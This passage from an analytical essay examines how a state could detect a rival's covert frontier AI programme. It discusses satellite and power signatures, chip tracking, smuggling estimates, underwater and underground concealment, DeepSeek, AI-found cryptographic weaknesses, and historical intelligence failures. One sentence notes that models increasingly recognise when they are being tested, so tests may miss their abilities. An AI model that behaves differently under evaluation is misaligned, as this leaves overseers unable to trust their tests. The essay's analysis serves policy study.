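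China is harder to survey. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) point out in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of the country's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own figure, based on more than 1,000 facilities, is over 24,000 MW. B's building would be less than 1/180 of a total that size.

### Heat and electricity

A thermal camera can help show whether the equipment inside a building is running. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes thermal images at 3.5-metre resolution, which FAS thinks is probably sharp enough to reveal useful features of a data centre. Steelworks and power stations are hot too, so thermal images are likely to be better for checking a suspected site than for finding one. Ordinary photographs can also show signs of activity. At Horinger, Epoch AI looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for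 coloured ghosting around the fans, which appears when the blades move between a satellite's exposures in different colours.

Electricity records show how much power a site draws and when. Data centres use nearly as much at night as during the day, which distinguishes them from most offices and shops but not from smelters, paper mills or cryptocurrency mines. The larger problem is that B's utilities hold these records and are unlikely to give them to A. B could also generate its own power, although a power station for 100,000 chips would be hard to overlook. FAS recounts that in April 2025 aerial photographs of the first Colossus site, in Memphis, showed 35 gas turbines, when the developer, xAI, had permits for 15.

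Data on heat and electricity use are more useful when combined with images of the building. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a site that looks like an ordinary building may still draw far more power than one would, so an operator who wants to hide it must disguise both its appearance and its power use.

### Construction and staff

FAS finds that satellite images are better for tracking a data center's construction than its operation. Cleared land, foundations and steel frames change the landscape over many months, while a finished data hall looks much the same from year to year. Before the roof goes on, analysts may also be able to estimate from the foundations how many rows of racks the owner plans to install.

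Construction also gives a rival time to react. At Horinger, the first building began operating about 20 months after land clearing started. Construction may be getting faster. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus in Ulanqab whose first 120 MW took less than a year to deliver. That is almost as much power as B's site would need. A rival that reviewed satellite images only once a year could miss the whole process.

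The workforce is another sign, but it reveals little about what a site is for. When Tan and colleagues visited, the zone around the campus had nearly 30,000 construction workers on 22 data-centre projects, according to a local report. It would be difficult to keep that many people quiet, but one more project among 22 would attract little attention. A running data centre needs far fewer people. Epoch AI treated parked cars as one sign that a Horinger building had opened, while FAS considers vehicles weak evidence because they show only that staff are probably there. Governments can also watch where AI researchers take jobs or encourage whistleblowers to come forward, though a small site has fewer employees who might talk.

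### Counting the chips

A government could also track chips from the factories onward, which is feasible because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China and nearly 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

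The bound is very loose, since a million H100s would roughly match Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre. It may not even be an upper bound, because knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is. B could have a well-known company put 100,000 of its chips in a secret building without changing the totals. The count would be more useful against an unknown buyer than against a government that can enlist its country's largest companies. It also does not show what the chips are for, because a company that wants to run a shopping assistant orders the same chips as one that wants to automate AI research.

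### Smuggled chips

American export controls have barred many of the best AI chips from China since 2022, so some of the chips there arrived illegally and do not appear in ordinary sales figures. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence range 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, or about a third of China's AI computing power at the time.

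The researchers estimated the total in two ways. First, they added up the quantities in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. About half of this comes from one case, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting equipment worth $2.5 billion. The researchers reduced this sum to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up by assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, which gave 530,000. Second, they multiplied the likely number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each handles and adjusted for chips that bypass these sellers, which gave about 700,000. The published figure combines the two results.

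The weakest part of the calculation is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible and based its central guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The newsletter ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents is fairly close to Epoch AI's, but the two are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from an earlier CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its model of the Chinese market from the same work.

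The smuggled chips would be enough for eight sites like Horinger, but nothing suggests that they are all in one place. Sellers told reporters about orders of a few hundred or a few thousand chips, and one order, worth $120 million, was for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. Export controls give such buyers a strong reason to hide their purchases from Nvidia and the American government, whatever they want the chips for. Secrecy is therefore weaker evidence of a covert project, meaning an AI programme whose existence, scale or purpose a state hides from its rivals. Epoch AI's estimate also leaves out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American rules generally permit.

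### Underwater and underground sites

All of this becomes harder if B hides the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to keep secret, but they cannot rule out a hidden one. They stress that there is little research on how well concealment works.

Teague and colleagues examined the exotic possibility of a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. A few small underwater data centres already exist, mainly because seawater cools them well. The capsule in Microsoft's experiment off Orkney, which ended in 2020, drew 240 kilowatts, so a cluster the size of B's would need more than 500 of them.

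An outsider would struggle to find such a cluster once it was running. Optical and radar satellites cannot detect something 35 metres underwater. In most open coastal waters, currents would spread the heat so widely that the change at the surface would be smaller than natural variation. The transformers would hum, but Teague and colleagues calculate that a listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to detect them, which usually means inside the other state's territorial waters. Ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at the same frequencies.

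Building the cluster would be much more conspicuous. It would need pressure vessels similar to those in full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can build, and satellites can watch the shipyards. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables, and commercial ships carry transponders that broadcast their positions. A state could avoid this scrutiny if it finished the work before anyone was watching or disguised it as a commercial project.

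It would still have to maintain the cluster. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected interruptions occurred about once every three hours. If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Not all would need a technician, but many common repairs involve unplugging or cleaning parts by hand, so ships would probably have to keep returning to the site. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a rich state that cared more about secrecy than efficiency would attempt this.

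Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites on land more likely than underwater ones. A mine or an excavated cavern is much easier to maintain, and its construction can pass for mining or civil engineering. An ordinary-looking industrial building is easier still, because deliveries and staff attract no attention. Once running, both may be easier to detect than an underwater site, because they need power and must release heat. Vibration sensors can help detect an underground site, but Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as tools for confirming a suspicion, because someone has to place them nearby.

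### The complex near Beijing

A military construction site outside Beijing shows how little these indicators can establish when a state has other reasons for secrecy. In January 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China was building a complex about 30 kilometres south-west of the capital. The site covers some six square kilometres and could be ten times the size of the Pentagon, according to Construction Briefing (2025), which summarised the story. A former American intelligence official told the newspaper that it was probably a secure command centre with partly buried bunkers, meant to replace a Cold War command centre.

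Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has suggested another use for the site. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* argues that its size, signs of underground construction and heavy security would all suit a hidden AI data centre. A nearby lake could cool the data centre and partly mask its heat. Webster says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a government committed to a secret programme would try to conceal any evidence.

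This last point is true but doesn't support the theory, since a site without a data centre would also produce no evidence of one. The features Webster lists are what one would expect of a wartime command centre. The site would also be an odd place for a secret data centre, because American intelligence agencies already watch it very closely, as AsiaNews (2025) reported. An ordinary factory building would probably attract no attention.

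The theory can be tested. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 130 MW of continuous power, probably far more than a command centre uses, so analysts could look for large power lines, substations or generating plant. The lake might expose the cluster rather than hide it. Teague and colleagues roughly calculate that 150 MW of waste heat could warm the surface of calm fresh water by about 0.7°C, or as much as 2.4°C in summer. If careful observation over several years found neither the power supply nor the heat, a very large cluster would be unlikely. A cluster of 1,000 chips would be almost impossible to exclude, because the command centre's own computers could produce the same signs.

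### Who uses the computers

Even if A's analysts establish that B's building contains about 100,000 H100-equivalents and has been running since the spring, they may not know who is using it. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, and Epoch AI's database of chip owners tracks ownership rather than use. For example, SpaceX's AI division owns the first Colossus site, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Such rental agreements are often secret, even in the United States.

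The building's exterior also reveals little about the work inside. Huawei's documents indicate that the Horinger campus has servers designed mainly for training and running large models, and Cottier and Bye think it probably serves many customers. Better algorithms, or a powerful model that B had not released, might leave no physical trace. Unless B agreed to inspections, A would know roughly how much computing power the site had, but not whether B was using it for commercial or military work.

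## Judging capability and purpose inside a programme

Even with a perfect count of B's chips, A would not know how good B's models are, because developers can get very different results from the same chips.

### What a chip count leaves out

Part of the difference comes from algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into capability. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods were a year ahead of the field would get as much from 100,000 chips as others get from about 280,000, while a developer a year behind would get the equivalent of about 35,000. A would count 100,000 chips in both cases, although their effective computing power would differ by a factor of eight. The actual gap would also depend on the size of the training run, because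 some improvements help large runs much more than small ones.

Capability can also rise after the main training run. DeepSeek made its reasoning model, R1, by further training V3, a model it had already finished. Some improvements need no training at all. In *Import AI 398*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a method from Meta in which one model proposes answers, a second scores them, and the first uses the scores to try again. With this method, existing models matched or beat specialised systems at tasks such as captioning images and video. Clark concludes that a few adjustments would almost always get much more out of today's models. B could therefore make its model more dangerous without buying or building anything. It could also switch most of its chips from serving customers to secret research by changing software.

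B itself may not know in advance what its next model will be able to do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that researchers lack a good basis for predicting a model's abilities from what went into it. Testing the finished model is more informative, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so even if A stole a copy of B's model, its tests might not reveal everything the model can do.

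### Arnold's objection to MAIM

MAIM requires A to recognise when B is getting close to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, doubts that the United States and China can observe each other well enough for this. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he gives four reasons: chips and data centres are poor proxies for progress, progress may come too fast to observe, development is spread over many organisations and sites, and the necessary spying may provoke the other side.

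To improve on the usual proxies, Arnold wants governments to track new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data. These advances matter a great deal, but governments cannot photograph them, and deciding to track them does not solve that problem. Chip counts are still useful for ruling out some capabilities, because a state with only a few thousand chips would struggle to run millions of copies of an advanced model, however clever its methods.

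Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario in which AI leaps to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. No intelligence service could keep up with that, but the forecast is extreme. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the process to take months or years. Even then, A might run out of time. Suppose a year passes between B automating its research and B gaining a decisive lead. If A takes four months to notice, three to confirm what it has seen and two to agree on a response, it has three months left to act. If the interval is only six months, A agrees on a response three months too late.

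Arnold counts at least a dozen American developers of frontier models, some with numerous sites, and thinks China may have the easier task in monitoring its rival because the American developers' security is so lax. More developers give a rival more to watch, but also more people who might talk. A developer could also spread one training run over several data centres so that none of them stood out. Clark reports that Google DeepMind found a way to do this with about a hundredth of the usual traffic between sites. The researchers trained models of up to 4 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) but only simulated larger ones, so they did not show that the method works at the frontier. The method also requires about the same total number of chips, which A could still try to count from the factory onwards.

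### The DeepSeek surprise

Arnold's main example is R1, which DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. According to *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, DeepSeek said that R1 compared well with leading Western models on important benchmarks, and its cost and computing power were reportedly a fraction of theirs. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* records that a week after the release, Nvidia lost $589 billion of its market value in a day. Arnold suggests that R1 may have shocked American intelligence agencies as well as investors.

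The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Arnold relies on an opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, which says that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised" and infers that the intelligence agencies had given no warning of what DeepSeek had achieved. But the article also acknowledges that most of the agencies' work is classified, and it mentions reports that some Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024. Chinese media had profiled the company in 2023 and described its pursuit of AGI, and the research firm SemiAnalysis had published several pieces on its capabilities. The officials' surprise could mean that analysts missed all this, or that they wrote warnings that nobody senior read.

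American officials also had an estimate from industry. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had told members of the National Security Council and others that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. Measured by release dates, the estimate was about right. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and R1, which roughly matched o1, appeared just over four months later. Officials may have taken "four to six months" as a comfortable lead, but it meant that a Chinese company could catch up with an American model within months of its release.

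Publicity also affected how much alarm a model caused. At about the same time, another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5. According to Clark, it scored 77.5 on competition mathematics problems, against 79.8 for R1 and 79.2 for o1. Moonshot did not publish the model's weights or offer Americans a website where they could try it, and the model caused much less alarm than R1. An analyst who relied on headlines would have known of only one strong Chinese developer when there were at least two.

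DeepSeek's costs caused the most confusion. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" put the final training run at 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The report stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the later training that turned V3 into R1. Anyone who took $5.6 million as the cost of a frontier programme would have overlooked the most expensive parts and concluded that dozens of states could afford one.

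The size of the training run is more worrying for a state that relies on satellites. The run would have taken about 57 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, such a cluster needs only about 2 MW, far below the level of about 10 MW at which they think satellites can reliably find a data centre.

Washington soon began to doubt DeepSeek's capabilities. According to *DeepSeek*, a discussion by fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, sceptics had suspected from the start that the company had used more money and computing power than it claimed. The Cipher Brief reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether DeepSeek had trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models. By June 2025 a senior American official was accusing DeepSeek of trying to obtain restricted chips through shell companies. The Japan Times (2025) described a growing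 conviction in Washington that the company's capabilities "may have been exaggerated" and relied heavily on American technology.

These suspicions concern how DeepSeek made R1. Anyone could check what R1 could do, because DeepSeek had published the weights. The suspicions still matter for threat assessment because a developer that depends on copying American models can follow closely but may find it hard to take the lead.

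### Cryptographic weaknesses found with unreleased models

Outsiders cannot test a model that its developer keeps to itself. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the American government and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. A state that could break widely used encryption might read its rivals' diplomatic and military messages, so this is a very clear case of a strategically important capability.

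It is unclear how important the findings are. The companies said they were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had said which standards were affected, or whether the findings weakened them or broke them completely.

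The American government knew about the AI companies' cryptographic discoveries before the public did. The first official word came on 2 December, when American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic had already paused its cryptography research in October, and Google had largely stopped its own in November, both at the NSA's request, according to a Reuters report (summarised in Faisal 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). If the discoveries prompted those pauses, a rival without sources inside the companies or the government went weeks without knowing about them.

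Careful readers had some warning. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher. These published results indicated where the research was heading. By late November rumours were spreading. In *Now It Can Be Told*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recounts how a cryptographer whom Anthropic had briefed posted a scrambled version of a forthcoming paper's title, so that he could later prove he had known it. Someone else used AI models to guess the title. That paper was about a different weakness that only a quantum computer could exploit. Aaronson had also heard rumours of immediate dangers to current encryption, but could neither trace nor dismiss them.

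Chinese journalists were following these events closely. Xinhua's *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026), by Hu Dingkun of the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, combined Aaronson's hints, the sudden appearance of an expert group to review cryptographic discoveries, and a report that someone had removed Anthropic's name from a session on a closed meeting's agenda. After the American announcement, Hu (2026) noted in *针对近期AI进展对加密技术的可能影响，美政企两界密集发声* that the agencies had written "companies" and "discoveries" in the plural, and inferred that more than one company had found more than one weakness. The joint statement, issued two days before that article appeared, had already confirmed at least that more than one company was involved.

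Others tried to work out what the weakness was. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how the programmer Filippo Valsorda studied which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out and suggested that the hidden discovery might be a way to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. He may be right, but the NSA has not confirmed it.

Almost all of these clues appeared because the companies had published results or had begun to brief people. A state laboratory that kept its work secret would have left far fewer, and counting its chips would not have revealed what its models had found. Soghoian adds that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. The next discovery may be harder to see from outside. The NSA has proposed that researchers on sensitive codebreaking work hold security clearances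 and that it see significant findings first. Such rules would also make American AI companies look more like parts of the state to an analyst in Beijing.

Washington faces the reverse problem. Researchers at Finnish and Chinese universities credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). The researchers published those findings, but Washington would have to learn by other means whether a Chinese laboratory has stronger unpublished results.

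### Sources inside a programme

Published papers are the easiest source to use because they describe methods and name the people who developed them. A Hoover Institution study of the researchers behind DeepSeek's first five papers found that nearly all of them had studied or trained in China, and more than half had never left the country for education or work. This suggests that DeepSeek does not depend on American universities for talent. It may also mean that American intelligence officers have few natural ways to meet its staff.

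When a government stops its researchers from publishing, outsiders may notice the missing papers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that Western journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. But AI companies often withhold their methods for commercial reasons, so a gap in the literature is weaker evidence of a secret government programme than it was in 1942.

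Open-weight models, which anyone can download, reveal more than papers do because a rival can test them directly. They establish the minimum that a state can build. If B publishes a model that can find flaws in software, B may have kept back a better one.

Insiders can report on a programme's purpose, which neither photographs nor benchmarks reliably reveal. An engineer might know that a team is automating AI research, that officials have asked for a military version, or that the new model has fallen short of expectations. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. AI staff can be willing to talk to outsiders. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report by Edouard and Jeremie Harris, whose company, Gladstone AI, advises the American government. A former OpenAI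 researcher told them about two vulnerabilities through which a state might steal the company's models, one of which had gone unaddressed for months after someone reported it internally. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated. If two consultants could learn this from a former employee, a foreign intelligence service might have learned it too.

Insiders see only part of a programme, however, and some have reasons to mislead, such as a defector's need to be useful to the state that takes them in. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist, and the American government used the story in its case for the 2003 invasion. Even a truthful defector's knowledge goes out of date. Someone who left a uranium enrichment plant could describe it usefully for years, but an AI researcher who left six months ago may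 know nothing about the current model.

Intercepted communications can be more recent, and their senders usually are not trying to persuade a spy. But staff on a secret project will probably discuss it as little as they can, and an intercepted boast about a breakthrough may be untrue. Scher suggests that governments could also track payments, which may reveal that someone is renting chips or hiring researchers.

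Spies can also get close to the machines. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) warns that American and Chinese companies increasingly rent space in the same buildings, especially in Southeast Asia. Shared buildings make up more than 90% of public data centres worldwide and hold about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. Owners rarely publicise who their tenants are, so a company may not know that a rival's staff have legitimate access to the next aisle.

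### Why AI research is harder to detect than weapons work

States have long used such sources to look for secret nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A state that wants a nuclear weapon, for example, has to obtain uranium or plutonium, which usually requires large and distinctive plants. In June 2026, Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked how governments could detect forbidden AI research if they agreed to stop developing superintelligence. Scher concludes that AI research appears harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and it needs relatively few chips.

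Scher bases the point about chips on an earlier study of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Developers had worked out around half of these innovations using fewer than eight H100-equivalents, which fit in a single server. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

This does not mean that a state could secretly reach superintelligence on a single server. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and several of the most important innovations show their full benefit only at scale. Frontier researchers therefore eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to detect. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development, few enough for an intelligence agency to follow many of the most important ones.

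Automated AI research would remove much of that second check, because copies of a model do not change jobs, attend conferences or complain to journalists. A state that already had a capable research model would need only the chips to run it, so agencies could not detect the work by watching for missing scientists.

### Monitoring and stealing look alike

All of this gives A a strong reason to spy on B, and B a strong reason to fear it. The best way for A to learn what B's model can do would be to copy the weights and test them, but A would then also have the model. Arnold writes that there is "a fine line" between monitoring a rival's progress and stealing secrets to get ahead of it. B's security staff might see that an intruder had reached the server where the weights were stored, but they could not tell whether A wanted to measure the model, use it or prepare to sabotage it, and A might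 not have decided. B would have good reason to assume the worst, since CNAS has publicly advised Washington to prepare to steal AGI technology if China develops it first.

Theft is a realistic fear. The Harris brothers learned of one case in which attackers stole intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre. They judged that AI companies could not stop a state from stealing their model weights, though researchers told them security had improved somewhat over the previous year.

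Arnold thinks such spying could start an escalation. The Cold War offers some reassurance, because the United States and the Soviet Union spied on each other constantly, and Soviet agents stole the design of the atomic bomb, without the two countries going to war over it. Spying did cause crises. When the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, the quarrel wrecked a summit in Paris. But a state that stole a bomb design still needed years of industrial work to build the bomb, while a state with enough chips could run a stolen model almost immediately. B would therefore have more to lose from a single intrusion than either superpower did, and less time to respond.

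B would most likely respond by improving its security. That would protect its model but also make it harder for A to see that B's work was harmless, if it was. Under MAIM, A might even interpret the new precautions as a sign that B had something worth hiding.

### Hiding progress and exaggerating it

States may also mislead each other on purpose. Arnold expects a state that fears sabotage to understate its progress, for example by spreading false reports that its models are behind. A simpler method would be to release only its second-best model. If the rival were deceived, the state would gain time.

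A state that is behind might exaggerate its capability to look too strong to bully, and a company might do so to impress investors. In 1955 Soviet commanders reportedly flew the same few bombers past foreign observers more than once, which helped to persuade American analysts that the Soviet fleet was much larger than it was. AI companies have plenty of reason to inflate their benchmark scores, whatever their governments would prefer. B's companies might therefore tell A that B is ahead while B's diplomats say it is behind.

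A state can test a rival's claim to have a remarkable model more easily than a claim that its best model is mediocre. It can wait for the rival to demonstrate the remarkable model and draw conclusions if that never happens, but no demonstration can prove that the rival has nothing better than a mediocre one. If the state catches the rival lying about its best model once, it will probably disbelieve the rival's later assurances, even true ones.

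## Missed programmes and false alarms

A's analysts can make two kinds of error, even if they count chips, read papers and question defectors carefully. A missed programme is a dangerous programme that a state fails to detect or to recognise as dangerous. A false alarm is a mistaken judgement that a dangerous programme exists or that a hostile act has occurred. Avoiding both errors is much harder than avoiding one, because A could easily avoid missed programmes by treating every data centre in B as a threat, or false alarms by ignoring every data centre.

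### What an alarm is worth

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a site like B's houses a covert project. A's analysts know of an indicator, perhaps a power supply far larger than the declared business needs, that appears at 80% of sites with a covert project and at 10% of innocent ones. The indicator appears at B's site. The chance of a covert project there is now about 30%, though many people would guess about 80%.

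To see why, imagine 1,000 such sites. Fifty house a covert project, and the indicator appears at 40 of them. The other 950 are innocent, and it appears at 95 of those. A gets 135 alarms, and only 40 are real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

The indicator is fairly good, but innocent sites are so much more common that they produce most of the alarms. The answer also depends heavily on the starting estimate, so two analysts who agree completely about the indicator could still disagree about the site. An analyst who began at 1% would end at about 7%, and one who began at 20% would end at about 67%.

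Suppose a second, equally reliable indicator also appears at B's site. If the two indicators are independent, meaning that the first does not make the second more likely at either kind of site, the second appears at 32 of the 40 real projects and at nine or ten of the 95 innocent sites. The chance that B's site is a covert project then rises to about 77%.

If the second report only repeats the first, as when an allied agency and a newspaper both describe the same satellite photograph, the chance is still 30%. Partial dependence is probably more common. For example, an aluminium smelter beside an innocent data centre might explain both the oversized power supply and the unusual heat. If half of the innocent sites that set off the first alarm also set off the second, the chance is about 40%. An analyst who wrongly assumed the two alarms were independent would tell A's leaders it was 77%.

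### Trading one error for the other

With the same two independent indicators, A could adopt different rules for deciding which of the 1,000 sites to treat as covert projects:

| A treats a site as a covert project if | Real projects found, out of 50 | Missed programmes | False alarms, out of 950 innocent sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either indicator appears | 48 | 2 | About 180 |
| The first indicator appears | 40 | 10 | 95 |
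| Both indicators appear | 32 | 18 | About 10 |

The evidence is the same in every row. If A moves from the strictest rule to the most lenient, it misses 16 fewer programmes but raises about 170 more false alarms. The best rule depends on how much harm each error would do. A needs better evidence to reduce both errors at once. If the first indicator appeared at only 1% of innocent sites, A could rely on it alone and have about 10 false alarms and 10 missed programmes.

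Governments have faced this trade-off for decades with secret weapons programmes, and later inquiries have established much of what their analysts got wrong.

### Iraq before 2003

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March and found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. In March 2005 the Silberman–Robb Commission, a presidential inquiry, reported that the intelligence community was "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war ..." about Iraq's weapons, as quoted by the Arms Control Association.

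The biological weapons claims show how dependent evidence can mislead. They relied mainly on Curveball, the defector who made up his account of mobile weapons laboratories. German intelligence passed on nearly 100 reports from him, and American military intelligence circulated them. The commission found that the American agency had not even tried to check whether he was reliable. Because the reports all came from one witness, their number added little support. Other sources seemed to back him up, but the Americans had labelled one of them a fabricator in May 2002. Nobody withdrew that man's reports, so analysts kept using them. When Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council in February 2003 that Iraq had biological weapons, the claim still came mainly from Curveball, according to the National Security Archive.

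Analysts saw suspicious lorries more and more often in satellite images of possible chemical weapons sites, and inferred that Iraq was becoming more active. The commission found that the United States had been photographing the sites more often, which could have explained the increase. Analysts could easily make the same mistake with data centres. Epoch AI's survey roughly tripled its coverage in a year, so its list of sites would have grown even if nobody had built anything.

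Analysts also disagreed about thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The Energy Department, whose experts knew most about centrifuges, thought they were more likely to be for ordinary rockets, and it was right. Most of the other agencies sided with the CIA.

The agencies made this error partly because they had previously made the opposite one. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than American analysts had believed. The analysts were determined not to miss such a programme again, and in effect they began to accept weaker evidence that one existed.

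Officials in Washington had a chance to correct themselves when UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. As The Nation's *Bush Threw Us a ‘Curveball’* points out, the inspectors were not finding weapons where American intelligence had said they would be. Suppose an official was 90% sure that Iraq had weapons, and thought each round of inspections had an 80% chance of finding signs of them if they existed and a 10% chance if they did not. After one round that found nothing, the official should have been 67% sure, and after a second independent round that also found nothing, 31% sure. Few officials seem to have lowered their confidence by nearly that much.

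### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and then secretly expanded its programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that was officially a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and did make some medicines.

Western governments had reasons for suspicion. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some distinguished American scientists found this plausible. Outside researchers were not able to visit the city until 1992, when they established that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day. By then Western intelligence agencies had learned about the programme from Vladimir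 Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. Before he defected, the agencies had suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty but had badly underestimated the scale and sophistication of the work.

The Soviet biological weapons programme was hard to recognise because the equipment that grows anthrax can also grow vaccines. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because its officials thought the weapons had little military value. This made it harder for them to believe that Soviet leaders would devote so much effort to such weapons.

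The Americans probably raised a false alarm in the same period. In 1981 they accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in South-East Asia with a fungal poison known as "yellow rain". Many scientists now think the supposed poison was bee droppings, though the American government never withdrew the charge. When evidence is this poor, a state can miss a real programme and raise a false alarm about the same rival at almost the same time.

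Of these cases, the Soviet programme is probably the closest to a covert AI project. A state can hide either kind of work inside a genuine civilian industry, and outsiders may need someone like Pasechnik to tell them what the equipment is for.

### Syria's reactor

In the spring of 2007 Israel showed the United States photographs from inside a large building in eastern Syria. American analysts had already seen the building in satellite images without knowing what it was. The photographs showed what looked like a nuclear reactor of a type North Korea uses to make plutonium.

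President George W. Bush later wrote that the CIA had high confidence that the building housed a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a nuclear weapons programme, because the agency could not find the plants needed to turn the plutonium into a bomb. Bush told Israel that he would not order a strike without more certainty about a weapons programme. Israel bombed the site that September. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

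American agencies use "low confidence" to describe the quality of the evidence behind a judgement, not the probability that the judgement is true. A leader who took it to mean "unlikely" would have misunderstood the CIA's advice. The CIA could have had low confidence that there was a weapons programme and still thought one quite likely. The reactor had no visible power lines to carry electricity away, which left few explanations other than making plutonium for a bomb.

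A's analysts might similarly have good evidence that B's building contains 100,000 chips but poor evidence of what they are for. They would find it harder to infer the chips' purpose than the CIA did with the reactor in Syria, because a large data centre has many ordinary uses.

### The RYAN warning system

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence agency, began looking for signs that the United States and its allies were preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The operation was called RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". The agency told its officers abroad to report indicators such as lights burning late in government offices, unusual numbers of cars outside them, and drives to collect blood.

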